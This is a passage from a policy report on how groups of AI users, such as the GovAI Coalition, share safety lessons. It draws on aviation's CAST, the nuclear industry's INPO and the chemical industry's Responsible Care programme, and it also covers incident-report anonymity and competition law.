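Users lead this group. Only government agencies can vote for the board or sit on it, according to the GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024). Suppliers may attend many of the meetings, but, according to its *Join the Coalition* page, the coalition excludes them from activities that may involve procurement, partly so that they don't get disqualified from later contracts. Early planning slides from the coalition show that the first phase was only for government agencies, which were to agree on their questions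 for suppliers.

The coalition published its first documents in March 2024, after about four months' work. They included a model AI policy, an incident response plan, and ten contract provisions on subjects such as performance, human oversight and auditing. Working-group members had spent hundreds of hours on the work outside their normal jobs. The list of questions for suppliers became the AI FactSheet, which the coalition compares to the nutrition facts on food packaging.

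*San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the coalition has more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies. In April 2026 San José's council approved the coalition's move to an independent non-profit organisation, partly to give it access to charitable funding. An agency joins by filling in a registration form, so membership is weak evidence that it uses the coalition's documents.

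### The FactSheet, item by item

The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that recognises cyclists and turns a traffic light green for them. The table applies every item in the coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* to such a system. The harms in the table are illustrative.

| Item | What the supplier has to explain | What could go wrong without a good answer |
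|---|---|---|
| Overview and purpose | Each function, with its options and default settings | The cameras also store pictures of passers-by |
| Intended domain | Where the system is meant to be used | The city puts a system for quiet streets at a tram crossing |
| Training data | What the model learned from, and whether the supplier had the rights to it | It misses cargo bikes because it has seen very few |
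| Test data | The data and conditions used in tests | Tests in sunshine hide failures on wet nights |
| Model information | The type of model, and any existing model it is built on | Lights in several cities fail together because they share a model |
| Update procedure | How often the model changes, and whether the city can keep the old one | An update makes the system miss cyclists it used to detect |
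| Inputs and outputs | What goes in, what comes out and what it connects to | The traffic light misinterprets the detector's signal |
| Performance metrics | How the supplier measures performance, the latest results, and how users can monitor it | The city never learns that the system misses one cyclist in five |
| Bias | Which biases the system has and how it handles them | It often misses hand-powered cycles used by disabled people |
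| Robustness | How it handles unusual cases, and whether it learns from people's corrections | A cyclist carrying a ladder gets no green light |
| Optimal conditions | When it works best, and how much data it needs | Workers mount the camera too far from the stop line |
| Poor conditions | When it works badly, and what errors it makes | Cyclists wait in fog until they lose patience and ride through a red light |
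| Explanation | How it explains its results, and who can understand them | Investigators can't tell why the light changed before a crash |
| Jurisdiction | Any relevant local or industry rules | The cameras break a state privacy law |
| Data protection | Security frameworks and certificates | Someone steals records of people's journeys |
| Monitoring | How users discover problems, and whether people can overrule the system | Traffic staff can't correct a light that keeps changing at the wrong time |
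| Managing bias | How anyone can monitor or reduce bias | The city knows about a weakness but can't adjust the system |
| Studies | Any study of bias or accuracy, and whether the agency can read it | The city has only the sales brochure to go on |
| Reporting problems | How the agency and its partners can report faults | Cyclists' complaints never reach the developers |
| Accessibility | Whether people with disabilities can use it | A technician with poor eyesight can't read the warnings |
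| AI strategy | The supplier's wider policy on responsible AI | The supplier has no plan for dealing with a serious fault |

The questions about updates and poor conditions are probably the most useful for safety here. A city that knows fog is a problem can run the light on a fixed timer in foggy weather. It can also test an update at one junction before allowing it at the rest, if the supplier lets the other junctions stay on the old version for a while.

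The supplier doesn't have to answer two questions that a safety engineer would want included: what accidents or serious faults its other customers have had, and what the light does if a camera or network connection fails completely. The coalition can partly make up for the first gap because its online registry lets agencies describe their experience with each supplier.

### What happens if a supplier won't answer

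The FactSheet has no pass mark and no penalty for leaving a box blank, so any consequences depend on the agency buying the system. In the coalition's model procedure, an agency first estimates the risk, mainly from how badly the system could harm people and whether they can opt out of it, which a cyclist can hardly do with a traffic light, for example. If the risk is high enough, the supplier must complete a FactSheet, and the agency's AI officer may ask for more detail before approving or rejecting the purchase. The agency then publishes the FactSheet of any system it approves.

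An agency can also attach the coalition's template contract terms, which require the supplier to provide a FactSheet and keep it up to date. But agencies can edit or ignore these terms, so a supplier that refuses them can sell to a less demanding city. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed that state governments make fact sheets a condition of winning and renewing contracts. A supplier that refused to provide one could then lose state business.

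The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* page warns that unrealistic expectations about transparency and accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail. A city that badly needs a product, or has only one bidder, may settle for an incomplete answer.

Suppliers can also complete the form without saying much. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people from suppliers and public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3, using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group. Suppliers did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One supplier wrote only that its data came from "proprietary methods".

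The answers on performance had just as little detail. Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 included no results, and 18 of those 21 named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. None of the suppliers that gave results had used a public dataset, so an agency couldn't easily check or compare the results.

One supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without giving the size of the test, which makes the figure hard to interpret. If the supplier asked 20 questions and got 18 right answers, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent. If it asked 2,000 and got 1,800 right, the range would be about 89 to 91 per cent. Even in a large test, the questions might have been much easier than those that residents ask.

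### Why the answers are so vague

Suppliers told the researchers that they treat completed FactSheets partly as advertisements, because the coalition publishes them in a searchable registry. They also expect competitors to read the FactSheets, and one supplier said of its methods, "that's our edge". Leaving the answers out of the registry might do little to keep them private, because public records laws can force an agency to release what a supplier tells it in writing.

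Some suppliers can't answer because they build their products on another company's general-purpose model. Many suppliers do this, and the company that made the model may not tell them what data it used. To save work, the coalition could ask that company once on behalf of all its members. Participants in the study suggested that the form include a standard set of options for the most common models.

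Agencies also contribute to the problem. Their staff may not have the expertise to judge a detailed technical answer, and one staff member told the researchers that they cared only about how a product solved their problem. The coalition's review mainly checks that a FactSheet is complete. Suppliers therefore have little reason to write more than a bland answer in each box.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as a test. In one case, a supplier gave an agency an honest but imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to treat the answer as a "gotcha". The researchers recommend that the coalition not base its planned quality certification on FactSheets alone, and that agencies add independent audits, pilots or tests. They had volunteered with the coalition and worked with its leaders, which if anything makes their criticism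 more convincing.

A city could learn much more about a cyclist detector by running it on an hour of video from its own junctions than by reading the FactSheet. It could count the cyclists that the system missed without knowing the supplier's secrets. If several cities used the same method and shared their results, each would also learn how the detector performs in weather and on road layouts missing from its own video.

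It is hard to say how widely agencies use the FactSheet. The coalition aimed to have 200 completed FactSheets in its registry by March 2025, but the researchers had only 39 to study that October, including some that weren't public. They report, though, that hundreds of suppliers and more than 300 public bodies have used the form. Many suppliers may therefore have sent it directly to agencies. The researchers could not study suppliers that refused to complete one. They also didn't look at whether agencies that used the FactSheet bought safer products, and no other published study appears to have done so.

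### Did narrow goals work better than broad ones?

The four groups differ a great deal in how much they try to cover.

| Group | What members work on | Main result | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDA 5050 | One interface | A detailed specification | Whether a robot obeys each message |
| Construction RX | 12 subjects, each with its own subcommittee | Shared tools, including a delivery system in trials | Whether materials arrive where they should |
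| Health AI Partnership | Adoption of AI across health care | 31 guides | Whether a hospital has carried out the steps |
| GovAI Coalition | Responsible AI across government | Questions, policies and contract terms | Whether a supplier has filled in the form |

It is easier to tell whether a product meets a goal when the goal is narrow. A tester can send a robot a message closing an aisle and check whether the robot stays out. It is much harder to decide whether a supplier has properly answered a question about bias that has to suit chatbots, traffic lights and tax software.

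But the VDA and VDMA kept their goal narrow partly by leaving safety out. Their specification defines messages precisely without covering how quickly a robot must stop for a person. A narrow goal helps safety only if it includes the harm that members want to prevent, as EMESRT's requirements for mining vehicles do. RAICo has the opposite problem because its purpose is much broader.

Broad goals seem to attract more members. The GovAI Coalition grew from about 50 agencies to more than 900 in under two and a half years, and a town can benefit from the coalition's model policy before buying any AI. A large membership also brings experience of many products, but members with little in common can agree only on general questions.

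Construction RX combines the two approaches. A broad organisation brings companies together, and narrower subcommittees do the work. The GovAI Coalition could try something similar. For example, agencies that want cyclist detectors could write a common test, limit the share of cyclists a system may miss at night, and publish each product's results. British regulators' experience with nuclear AI also suggests people can agree on more detail when they stick to one type of application.

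This comparison is only suggestive, because the four groups weren't chosen at random. They all left a public record, which a group that failed early might not have done. They also differ in more than the breadth of their goals. The VDA and VDMA are established associations that could pay a research institute, while the GovAI Coalition relied on people working in their spare time. A message format is also easier to specify than fairness. A better test would compare the 12 subcommittees of Construction RX, which share the same members and rules but include some with narrower tasks than others.

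## Does pooling lessons across companies reduce accidents?

No controlled study appears to have compared accidents at organisations that joined a consortium for AI users with accidents at similar organisations that didn't. There would be few such consortia to study. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, organisations currently learn about AI failures in isolation and share the lessons "inconsistently, if at all".

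Aviation, nuclear power and chemicals have pooled lessons for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results, which are encouraging in places but mixed overall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which argues that insurers should lead the sharing of AI incident data, overstates this evidence when it calls aviation's reporting programmes "highly effective at improving safety".

### How American aviation chose its safety measures

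Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major accidents, which killed 841 people. In February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent in ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, trade unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) that year and adopted the goal. Robert Matthews, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analyst who took part in the work, described it in detail in AeroSafety World (2007).

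Every member organisation sent someone senior enough to commit it to action. CAST was voluntary, but once its members had agreed on a measure, they expected one another to support it. Nobody could pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent. The work went roughly like this:

1. Analysts listed the fatal accidents and destroyed aircraft of American airlines from 1987 to 1996, as a baseline.
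2. CAST started with the three biggest killers: flying a working aircraft into the ground, accidents during approach and landing, and loss of control in flight.
3. For each type, a team reconstructed accidents event by event and listed measures that might have prevented them. Ten crashes into the ground produced 106 possible measures.
4. A second team asked whether each measure was technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations, quick enough, free of lengthy rule-making and acceptable to the public.
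5. That team merged the best measures into a few projects, each with a cost, a date and someone responsible. There were eight for crashes into the ground.
6. A permanent group estimated how much of the risk in the old accidents each project would remove, and tracked whether members carried it out.

CAST rejected expensive measures that would have added little safety. By October 2007 it had completed 40 of its 65 projects. It estimated that its plan would cost $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year in accident costs.

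A consortium of robot users could copy most of this method without aviation's budget. The fourth and sixth steps are probably the most useful, because they give members a reason to reject a project that a colleague favours. The second step is harder to copy, since AI users don't yet have a ten-year list of accidents to rank.

### Did accidents fall by 80 per cent?

Fatal airline accidents fell sharply, but the size of the fall depends on the measure. Matthews reports a 73 per cent reduction in risk by the end of the government's 2007 financial year. Occupational Health & Safety's *Fatal Airplane Crashes Drop 65 Percent* (2007) reports a 65 per cent fall in the fatal accident rate over the ten years to September 2007, a measure closer to the one the commission had asked for. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports that the risk of death fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008.

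CAST's analysts estimated the 73 per cent by working out how much risk the completed projects should have removed from the accidents in their historical records. The figure would apparently have been much the same however many aircraft had crashed in 2007. The 65 per cent does reflect actual crashes, but fatal airline accidents are so rare that one or two more could change it noticeably.

Other changes were also making flying safer, and the FAA credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The commission set its goal after an unusually bad 30 months, so the accident rate would probably have fallen somewhat without any programme. Because almost the whole American industry took part, there were no similar airlines outside CAST to compare with its members.

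*Aviation Safety*, a 2000 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, supports CAST's choice of targets. The problems CAST had picked accounted for more than three-quarters of fatal commercial accidents between 1988 and 1997. CAST therefore probably deserves a good part of the credit for the fall, though nobody can say how much.

Pooled data revealed a problem with the system that warns airline pilots when they are too close to the ground. Operators responsible for 99 per cent of American commercial flights contribute to a shared data programme, and its analysts learned that pilots were starting to disregard some warnings that seemed wrong or overcautious. The analysts identified what set off the false alarms, and CAST developed two measures to reduce them. Reports of false alarms then dropped, though the FAA doesn't give the figures.

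An airline on its own might have blamed a few odd alarms on one airport or one crew. Odd alarms can also make users lose trust in a safety monitor on a robot arm, and several sites pooling their reports would be more likely to notice the problem than one site alone.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the warning signs had been on record for years.

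Michigan Public (2025) reports that between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters had 15,214 "close-proximity events" near the airport, about 16 for every 1,000 commercial take-offs and landings. In 85 of these events, or about one every two weeks, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that the FAA did not analyse the data sufficiently or act in time. It also concludes that the FAA failed to act on recommendations from local air traffic staff and from helicopter operators who had raised concerns. Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds* reports that officials reviewed near-collisions one at a time, and that the NTSB found no evidence of the annual helicopter route reviews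 the FAA was supposed to carry out.

The collision had other causes too. The FAA had placed the helicopter route very close to a runway approach. Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) reports that controllers relied too much on pilots to see and avoid each other. According to FlightGlobal, the helicopter was at 300 feet on a route with a 200-foot limit.

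By 2007 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) had set up a team on remaining risks, including midair collisions, and the Department of Defense, which the Army belongs to, was a member. But CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023), a chart that ranks types of accident by how much they contributed to the risk of death, has no category for midair collisions. A ranking of past accidents gives no weight to a type that didn't happen during the period, however many near misses there were.

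The collision shows that organisations can collect excellent data on a hazard and still leave it in place, though one accident doesn't cancel out two decades of improvement. A consortium that records near misses also has to decide how many will trigger action and who must then act.

### Reactor operators as hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran American reactors responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety at all of them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* describes INPO as a private regulator funded by the industry. INPO's first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an excellent safety record.

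INPO comes closer than CAST to a group of end users policing itself. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other companies' reactors, grade each plant. Chief executives learn how their plants compare at a closed meeting of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection can embarrass a company and raise its insurance costs.

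*Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, explains why the managers of rival companies accepted this. After Three Mile Island, a serious accident at any reactor could have turned the public and the government against all of them. A company couldn't protect itself just by running its own reactors well, so it had good reason to care about the worst-run plant in the country.

Rees considers INPO a success, but it had unusual advantages. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that INPO had few members and that government regulation limited competition between them. INPO could also turn to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice, INPO showed the regulator its assessment of a plant. The regulator then carried out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered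 a shutdown.

Rees's conclusion is hard to test with statistics. All American reactor operators joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The regulator also tightened its rules after the same accident, and operators were gaining experience every year. Published statistical studies of reactors do not appear to separate INPO's effect from these other changes. The case for INPO therefore depends mainly on Rees's account of how it worked, which is plausible but can't be used to estimate how many accidents INPO prevented.

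### The chemical industry's programme without sanctions

The chemical industry faced a similar threat. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's US trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s and required all its members to join.

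Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but set no targets for results. King and Lenox note that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the codes.

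In 1992, campaigners telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required plants to make public (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). Only 58 per cent of the plants responded, and only 17 per cent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members among about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They measured toxic emissions instead of accidents, because accidents are too rare to be a useful measure for a single firm. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size that made similar products. Members started out polluting more than comparable firms, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly.

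When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But that test relied entirely on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully from the start, which would have made their emissions look higher. The safest conclusion is that the study found no sign of a benefit. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a consortium that looked only at its members' progress would have thought the programme was working.

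Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied a longer period, from 1988 to 2001, and found a worse outcome. They estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside it.

### Fewer accidents, but how many fewer?

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

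Member plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But firms with more dangerous plants may be more likely to join, so the raw comparison could make the programme look worse than it is. To correct for this, the economists looked for something that would push a firm to join without affecting its accidents, and chose the share of its toxic releases that came under new air pollution rules. A firm that already had to cut those releases could join at little extra cost, and the equipment it installed to clean its exhaust air would do little to prevent explosions or falls.

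| Method | Reduction in accidents per 100 member plants a year |
|---|---|
| Correcting for firms' decision to join | 2.99, or 69% |
| Matching each member plant with similar non-member plants | 0.66 |

The larger estimate is hard to believe because it implies that member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme, nearly four times the actual rate at non-member plants. This is possible, because members were larger and operated in dirtier parts of the industry. But the economists' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that the result was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and that there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. The smaller estimate is a cut of roughly 30 per cent, which is easier to believe and would still be well worth having.

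Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest why a programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. Chief executives had to sign an annual report on their firm's safety and environmental performance, and executives from leading firms put pressure on lagging firms at quarterly meetings. More attention from executives can prevent accidents fairly cheaply, and the firm saves on liability and insurance. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the firm.

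### Did outside certification help?

From 2005 the association required independent auditors to certify its members. This seemed the obvious way to fix a programme in which companies had assessed themselves.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examines 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. It compares the change in accidents after 2005 at plants in the self-regulation programme with the change at other plants, to account for anything that affected the whole industry. Certification had no statistically significant effect on how likely or severe accidents were.

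*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no significant average effect on emissions either, though an earlier version of the work had pointed to a reduction. But Andrew King, one of the programme's first critics, writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that later research suggested the industry's reforms had done some good. Those reforms included outside checks and a system for disciplining members.

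The accident study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It had 10,315 yearly observations of plants, which would include only about 115 to 165 accidents if accidents were about as common as in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data. The researchers had to divide those accidents between members and non-members, and between the periods before and after 2005.

There may also have been little left to improve. In their 2014 working paper, Li and colleagues found that membership itself had no significant effect on accidents between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the programme worked mainly in its early years, or that other firms caught up.

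Another possible reason is that the auditors certified a company's management system, so they could confirm that a plant had a procedure for investigating leaks without checking whether the plant had fewer leaks. AI users could make the same mistake by hiring an auditor to confirm only that every member has an AI policy and an incident form.

### When members have similar problems

Two other studies examine what makes shared learning work, but neither measures accidents. Lester and McCabe (1993), in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing*, compared how well reactors ran in France and the United States as operators gained experience. France had highly standardised plants and usually built several reactors on one site. American companies had bought several types of reactor, and because the industry was fragmented, fewer sites had more than one. Lester and McCabe concluded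 that this variety had considerably reduced the operating performance of American reactors.

A reactor that runs smoothly isn't necessarily safer, and France and the United States differ in many other ways. But the finding fits the earlier point that robot hours are hard to pool when sites use different equipment or software. It suggests that companies may learn more from each other by buying the same machines than by holding more meetings.

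Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002), in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, studied about 145 research consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. They counted members' patents in each consortium's field. Many firms belonged to several consortia, so the researchers could compare the same firm's patenting across them.

Firms did better in consortia whose members worked on similar technologies. They seemed to do worse alongside firms that sold the same products, but this result disappeared in the strictest test. Spending made surprisingly little difference, though the researchers had only rough data on it. Joining a consortium raised patenting by only about 5 per cent in one of the stricter comparisons with non-members.

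RAICo's members fit this pattern well, since they need similar robots and don't compete for customers. EMESRT's mining companies use similar trucks but sell many of the same minerals. This competition may not cause the usual problem because they compete on the cost and quality of their ore rather than on their collision alarms.

Two of the Japanese findings weaken the case for one team with one practical goal. Consortia did better at basic research than at applied work, and centralised ones did not do clearly better than those whose members worked separately. The first result may matter less for nuclear sites, because applied research probably causes trouble mainly when members hope to sell the product. The second suggests that a single laboratory may not be worth its cost. However, the researchers had data on how consortia were organised for only about a third of their sample, and patents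 are a poor measure of safety.

The government often required that patents from joint research belong to the consortium, and Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that member firms held back useful discoveries until they could own them. Patenting in the targeted fields levelled off as the typical consortium was ending, then rose sharply afterwards. If a safety consortium claims ownership of everything its members find, they may similarly delay reporting a weakness until they have patented the fix.

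### The conditions that recur

All three safety programmes began with shared exposure, meaning that one company's accident could harm the others. Shared exposure seems to be effective at bringing rivals together, but it can't explain why some programmes did better than the chemical industry's, which had it too.

When one company's accident harms the others, the group can end up protecting its reputation instead of improving safety. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major crisis, and less once the industry had formed a new institution. Better safety may partly explain the decrease, but King and Lenox point out that a trade association can also protect its members by improving the industry's image without fixing the underlying problem.

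The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) had a measurable goal, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades every plant. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, let each company choose its own targets. A numerical measure is useful mainly because members can see when they are failing, as long as it is based on harm and not paperwork.

INPO's inspectors knew how to run a reactor, so they could notice things that a general auditor would miss. AI users have little that compares. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that databases of AI incidents cover many industries at once and lack aviation's specialist investigators. One of the largest includes both a patrol robot that drove away homeless people and a chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. It would be hard to find one investigator qualified to examine both. A group of hospitals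 or mines could more easily send one member's engineers to investigate another's accident.

The evidence on sanctions is less clear than King and Lenox expected. INPO was backed by a regulator that could close a plant. CAST is voluntary, but the FAA can increase its surveillance of an airline that hasn't considered the risks CAST identifies. Responsible Care had almost no penalties in its early years, and its members polluted no less, but the programme may have reduced their accidents during that period.

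The difference may come from who bears the harm. A company that has an explosion loses workers, equipment and money, so advice and some pressure from its peers may be enough. When a company pollutes, much of the harm falls on others, and advice alone probably won't change that. This is only a reasonable guess, because it is based on three programmes.

### Which conditions do AI user groups have?

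The table compares four of the groups from earlier sections. The entries on shared exposure are judgements, since nobody has measured it.

| Group | Measurable safety goal | Shared exposure | Inspection | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAICo | None in common, though the NDA has a target | Strong, because an accident at one nuclear site could restrict work at others | By regulators, with no known peer inspections | Regulators can stop work at a site |
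| EMESRT | Requirements for products, but no target for collisions | Moderate | None by the group | None by the group, though members can refuse to buy a product |
| Health AI Partnership | None known | Weak to moderate | None known | None known |
| GovAI Coalition | None | Weak to moderate | It checks whether suppliers' forms are complete | None by the group, though an agency can reject a supplier |

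RAICo is the most similar to INPO because it has few members, dangerous sites and a strong regulator overseeing them. It could add peer inspections fairly cheaply, with Sellafield's engineers examining a robot at AWE and AWE's engineers examining one at Sellafield, as far as security rules allow. It would still need a common safety goal.

EMESRT resembles the early Responsible Care programme in that its members can help write requirements and then ignore them. This may matter less than it seems, because a mining company suffers directly when one of its trucks hits someone, so it has a reason to adopt good advice even without a threat of expulsion.

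When a hospital's AI system misses a patient's illness, or a local government's system wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the patient or resident bears most of the harm and may never find out that software was involved. In this respect, the harm is more like pollution from a chemical plant than an explosion at one. If the chemical industry is any guide, voluntary guidance and questionnaires will be less effective against it, and the groups will need regulators, insurers or buyers who can impose penalties.

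None of these groups could use accident counts to show an effect on serious accidents. If membership halved a rate of 1.5 serious accidents per 100 sites a year, a study would need about 3,300 combined years of operation from members' sites, and as many from similar non-member sites, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Five sites would take more than 650 years to supply the members' half of the data.

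A small group therefore has to count something more frequent than accidents, and decide in advance how it will respond. Glovebox operators might agree, for example, that if a detector misses three blades in a month at any site, every site will stop using it until engineers have found out why. They would also have to name the person who makes that decision.

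## What limits cooperation: secrecy, competition law, liability and cost?

Glovebox operators can respond together to missed blades only if each reports its own misses. A site may be reluctant to do so because a regulator might open an investigation, an injured worker's lawyer might obtain the report, or a newspaper might print it. At a nuclear site, a detailed account of how a robot failed could also help someone cause the same failure deliberately.

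### Suppliers' secrets

A supplier may have spent years collecting its training data, and a competitor that learned what was in it could copy the product. ONR advises sites to consider intellectual property, evidence and updates early in their dealings with a supplier. A site has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, and a group of sites asking for the same evidence has more than a single site.

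Some sites avoid much of the problem by building the AI themselves. In ONR's 2025–26 sandbox, the weld reader and the sludge system were both in-house projects, so the sites could inspect the models and the data. The nuclear sector is short of the skills needed for this. In-house developers may still start from someone else's model or software, and ONR wants rigorous records of where all such parts came from, partly because attackers could tamper with the parts.

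A supplier that won't show its model to customers may still let an independent laboratory test it. The laboratory can report how many blades the model missed without revealing how the model works. Customers then know how it performed on the test images, but can't tell whether the training data included anything like their own gloveboxes.

### What anonymity costs

American aviation found a way to get people to report their own mistakes. In 1976 NASA began collecting reports from pilots so that they wouldn't have to confess to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. NASA's analysts may phone the person who wrote a report to ask for details. They then remove anything that could identify the person or the airline, and publish reports in a database. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days, as long as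 it wasn't deliberate and involved no crime or accident.

A robot users' group could copy this arrangement, but removing identities also removes information that engineers need. The table shows this problem using an invented report of a missed blade.

| Detail in the report | Whom it could identify | What other sites lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of arm and software version | The only site that uses them | Whether their own software has the fault |
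| Date and time | The team on shift | Whether the supplier had just updated the model |
| Camera image | The site, from the glovebox's layout | An example for testing or retraining their detector |
| Task | The site that does that work | Whether they do anything similar |
| Worker's experience | The worker | Whether better training might help |

Anonymity is hardest to protect in small groups, which are also the groups that find it easiest to act together. If three of five sites use the same arm and only one of those three cuts pipe, the others can tell which site made a mistake from a report that mentions the arm and the pipe.

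Organisations that share safety reports may do better to drop anonymity among themselves. Members' engineers could read the full report under a confidentiality agreement, and outsiders could get a short summary. Members would have to trust one another not to use a report against the site that wrote it. Security rules may still prevent a site such as AWE from sharing images.

Members that don't trust one another enough to share raw reports can send them to a third party, such as a university. The third party can keep a record of who sent each report for a few months, so that it can pass on questions, and then delete that record. Members have to pay for this service and rely on the third party to notice what matters. A single store of everyone's failure reports is also an attractive target for hackers.

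American hospitals also have legal protection under a 2005 federal law. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a registered patient safety organisation, and lawyers generally can't use that analysis in a malpractice case. Hospitals could compare an AI system's mistakes in this way. The patient's medical records remain available, but an injured patient may never see the most candid account of what went wrong.

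Protecting the organisation doesn't necessarily protect the worker who spoke up. British law protects workers from retaliation when they report certain dangers to their employer or to listed regulators, but a consortium doesn't automatically count as either. Its members could agree not to punish anyone for an honest report, except in cases of recklessness.

### What competitors may agree on

Competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) prohibits agreements that restrict competition. The legal risk depends heavily on what the members agree to do. The ratings below are rough because the outcome also depends on the market.

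| Agreement | Example | Usual risk | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety data | Hospitals compare an AI system's missed cases | Low | Adding prices, costs or buying plans |
| Setting minimum requirements | Mines publish what a collision alarm must do | Low to moderate | Making them compulsory, or writing them to suit one supplier |
| Buying jointly | Several sites hold one tender for a robot arm | Moderate | Controlling a large share of purchases |
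| Refusing a supplier together | Members agree that none of them will buy its product | High | Having enough buying power to drive it out of the market |

The European Union issued new guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2023. White & Case's *The new EU horizontal cooperation antitrust rules* explains that some joint research falls within a safe harbour, and that the guidelines help companies assess other kinds of cooperation themselves. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The new EU horizontal cooperation antitrust rules* (2023) lists the relevant questions for information exchanges, including whether the data is commercially sensitive, whether it describes individual companies, and how old it is. The guidelines also cover exchanges through third parties, so a university that collects incident reports from companies can't lawfully pass one company's pricing plans to a competitor.

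Simmons & Simmons' *What’s in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?* notes that competitors can create a database of suppliers with sustainable or unsustainable value chains without raising competition concerns. This example from the guidelines assumes that members remain free to buy from anyone in the database. Such a database is close to a registry of AI fact sheets, but the example is only an analogy because it concerns sustainability rather than AI safety.

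British rules are similar. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its *Guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* in August 2023. Linklaters' *UK buying groups get some pointers in the new Horizontal Guidance* says that genuine joint purchasing isn't generally a restriction "by object", meaning one so harmful that the authority need not prove its effects. A buyers' cartel or a joint boycott can be such a restriction. CMS's *Collaborating with competitors?* explains that an agreement that restricts competition may still be exempt if its efficiency gains outweigh the restriction.

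### Why American groups have less guidance

In December 2024 the two American competition agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The FTC, which voted 3–2 for the withdrawal, told businesses to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. The withdrawal removed a simple test of size. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agencies had presumed many collaborations lawful if the participants together held no more than 20 per cent of each affected market.

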